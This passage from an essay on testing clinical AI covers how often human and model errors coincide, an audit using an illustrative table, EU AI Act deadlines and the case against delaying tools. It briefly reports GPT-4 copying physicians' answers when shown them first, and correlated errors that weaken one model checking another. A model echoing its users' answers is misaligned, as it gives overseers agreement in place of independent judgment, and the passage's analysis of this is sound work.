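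The trial planted no errors, so it can't show how well physicians reject harmful advice. A scoring scheme that rewards completeness also favours long lists, and a busy doctor may have left out some items because she thought they were obvious. The comparison between physicians who used the AI and those who didn't is even weaker, because the physicians chose for themselves whether to use it.

### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

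A second reader helps only when it is right on cases that the first gets wrong. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital measure this before adopting a language model. Doctors record their own diagnosis and plan for a set of cases, the model gets the same information, and both are marked against the same reference answers. The researchers illustrate the audit with invented results for 1,000 cases:

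| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 80 | 15 |

Doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases. In fact, both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, 2.1 times as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool when this ratio is above a limit set beforehand, such as 1.2, with a tighter limit for cases that could end in serious harm.

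A limit of 1.2 seems too strict for deciding whether to release a tool. Some cases are hard for everybody, so most pairs of readers will share more errors than chance predicts. In the example, the model is right on 80 of the doctors' 95 errors, which could be a large benefit if the doctors can recognise when it is right and reject the 60 errors that only the model makes. The limit is also hard to test. The researchers calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The ratio is more useful as a warning against multiplying the two error rates and promising the result.

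Real data suggest that the overlap between human and AI errors varies a lot. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. They also cite a mammography study in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult were difficult for AI too. Errors also overlapped in the lung pathology trial. In at least 81 of the 120 readings where the model was wrong, the pathologist had also been wrong without it. If the errors had been independent, they would have coincided in about 20. The readings probably come from only a few cases, so the size of the overlap is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain it.

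Using a second model as the checker has the same weakness. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated. The correlations were high among the more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. In NOHARM, review by a different model still worked better than self-review, by 2.6 points on average.

The audit tests doctors and the model separately. When they work together, doctors may defer to the model, or the model may copy the doctors' answers, as GPT-4 did in the trial where it was shown them first. The researchers therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit with doctors using the tool. Their proposal contains no data of its own, and they know of no hospital that has published such a table for its own cases.

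### What the rules require in late 2026

The strictest general law is the European Union's AI Act, which puts special duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives safety components in transport and in robot-assisted surgery as examples. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, including medical devices.

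Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists what overseers should be able to do, such as understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Neither article specifies what share of wrong answers users must catch.

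Awareness is a weak substitute for that evidence. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial did worse with flawed advice despite their training. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects two causes of the bias, the tool's design and the setting in which people use it. A supplier could still choose a joint test to show that its oversight measures work. Europe's standards bodies are still writing the technical standards. A supplier that follows them will be presumed to comply (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026), so a standard that included tests with users would have a large effect.

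Other guidance differs in how much it asks about users:

| Guidance | Status | What it asks about people |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization, 2024 | Advice | Human oversight |
| US Food and Drug Administration, 2025 | Draft guidance on AI in medical devices | Human oversight |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary US framework for organisations | Human oversight |
| DECIDE-AI | Guideline for reporting early clinical studies | Evidence on human factors and safety |
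| CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI | Guidelines for reporting trials and their plans | How people and the AI interact |

Amoei and colleagues say that guidance for clinical AI, including the two health documents, consistently calls for oversight but rarely specifies where to put it or how to tell whether it works. AI Frontiers makes a similar complaint about the NIST framework and Article 14. The reporting guidelines come closest to calling for evidence about users. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* describes DECIDE-AI as the guideline for early use in clinics, with an emphasis on human factors and signs of harm. But reporting guidelines only cover what researchers should write up once they run a study. They don't require a supplier to run one, and they set no pass mark.

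The EU's dates also leave a gap, because high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the new duties only if their design later changes significantly. Separate rules cover systems meant for public authorities. A private hospital that buys a head-injury tool in early 2028 may have to use its contract to ask for evidence about users, because the Act may never require it.

### Whether testing delays useful tools

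Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Europe already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus merely bought time. A test that needs hundreds of doctors would add to the burden, and a small supplier might not be able to afford it.

Delay can harm patients too. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied 9,938 patients at one hospital centre where software warned staff about those who were getting worse. The programme was associated with a 10.4 percentage point lower risk of emergency calls, intensive care transfers or cardiac arrest. If the programme caused that difference, withholding it from 100 such patients would mean about ten more of these events. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so the true benefit may be smaller. NOHARM also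 suggests that delay can do harm, because every model tested had less potential for severe harm than taking no action. But patients usually get some care without the tool, so doctors working without it are a fairer comparison.

The objection applies only if the tool awaiting release is good. The first Epic Sepsis Model was already widely used when researchers at Michigan found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases in their hospital. A hospital can't tell from a supplier's accuracy figure which of these two examples its new tool will resemble.

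Most of the delay is avoidable if the hospital starts with small tests that could stop the release. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* describes several that can be done during a purchase, including scenarios the hospital writes itself, usability tests and trial installations. Ohio State University reports that most of its earlier joint tests had only 20 to 30 participants, which is enough to find a serious problem. If 12 of 20 doctors miss the seeded error in the worst row of the grid, the true miss rate is probably at least 39%, and the hospital can send the tool back within a week. If none of the 20 misses it, the true rate could still be almost 14%, so a small test can justify rejecting a tool but not relying on it. Larger tests can follow while the tool runs silently, and several hospitals could share the cost.

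How much testing is enough also depends on what the tool does. A retrieval tool that finds the right page of a guideline for a doctor to read needs less testing than one that tells her to send patients home. The hospital can release a tool only for the situations in which it has passed testing. Here, the tool could give an estimate only when the medication list has arrived and otherwise display "no list, no estimate". That display needs its own row in the grid, because in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment on respiratory failure, clinicians left more conditions untreated when the tool withheld its prediction than when they had no tool.
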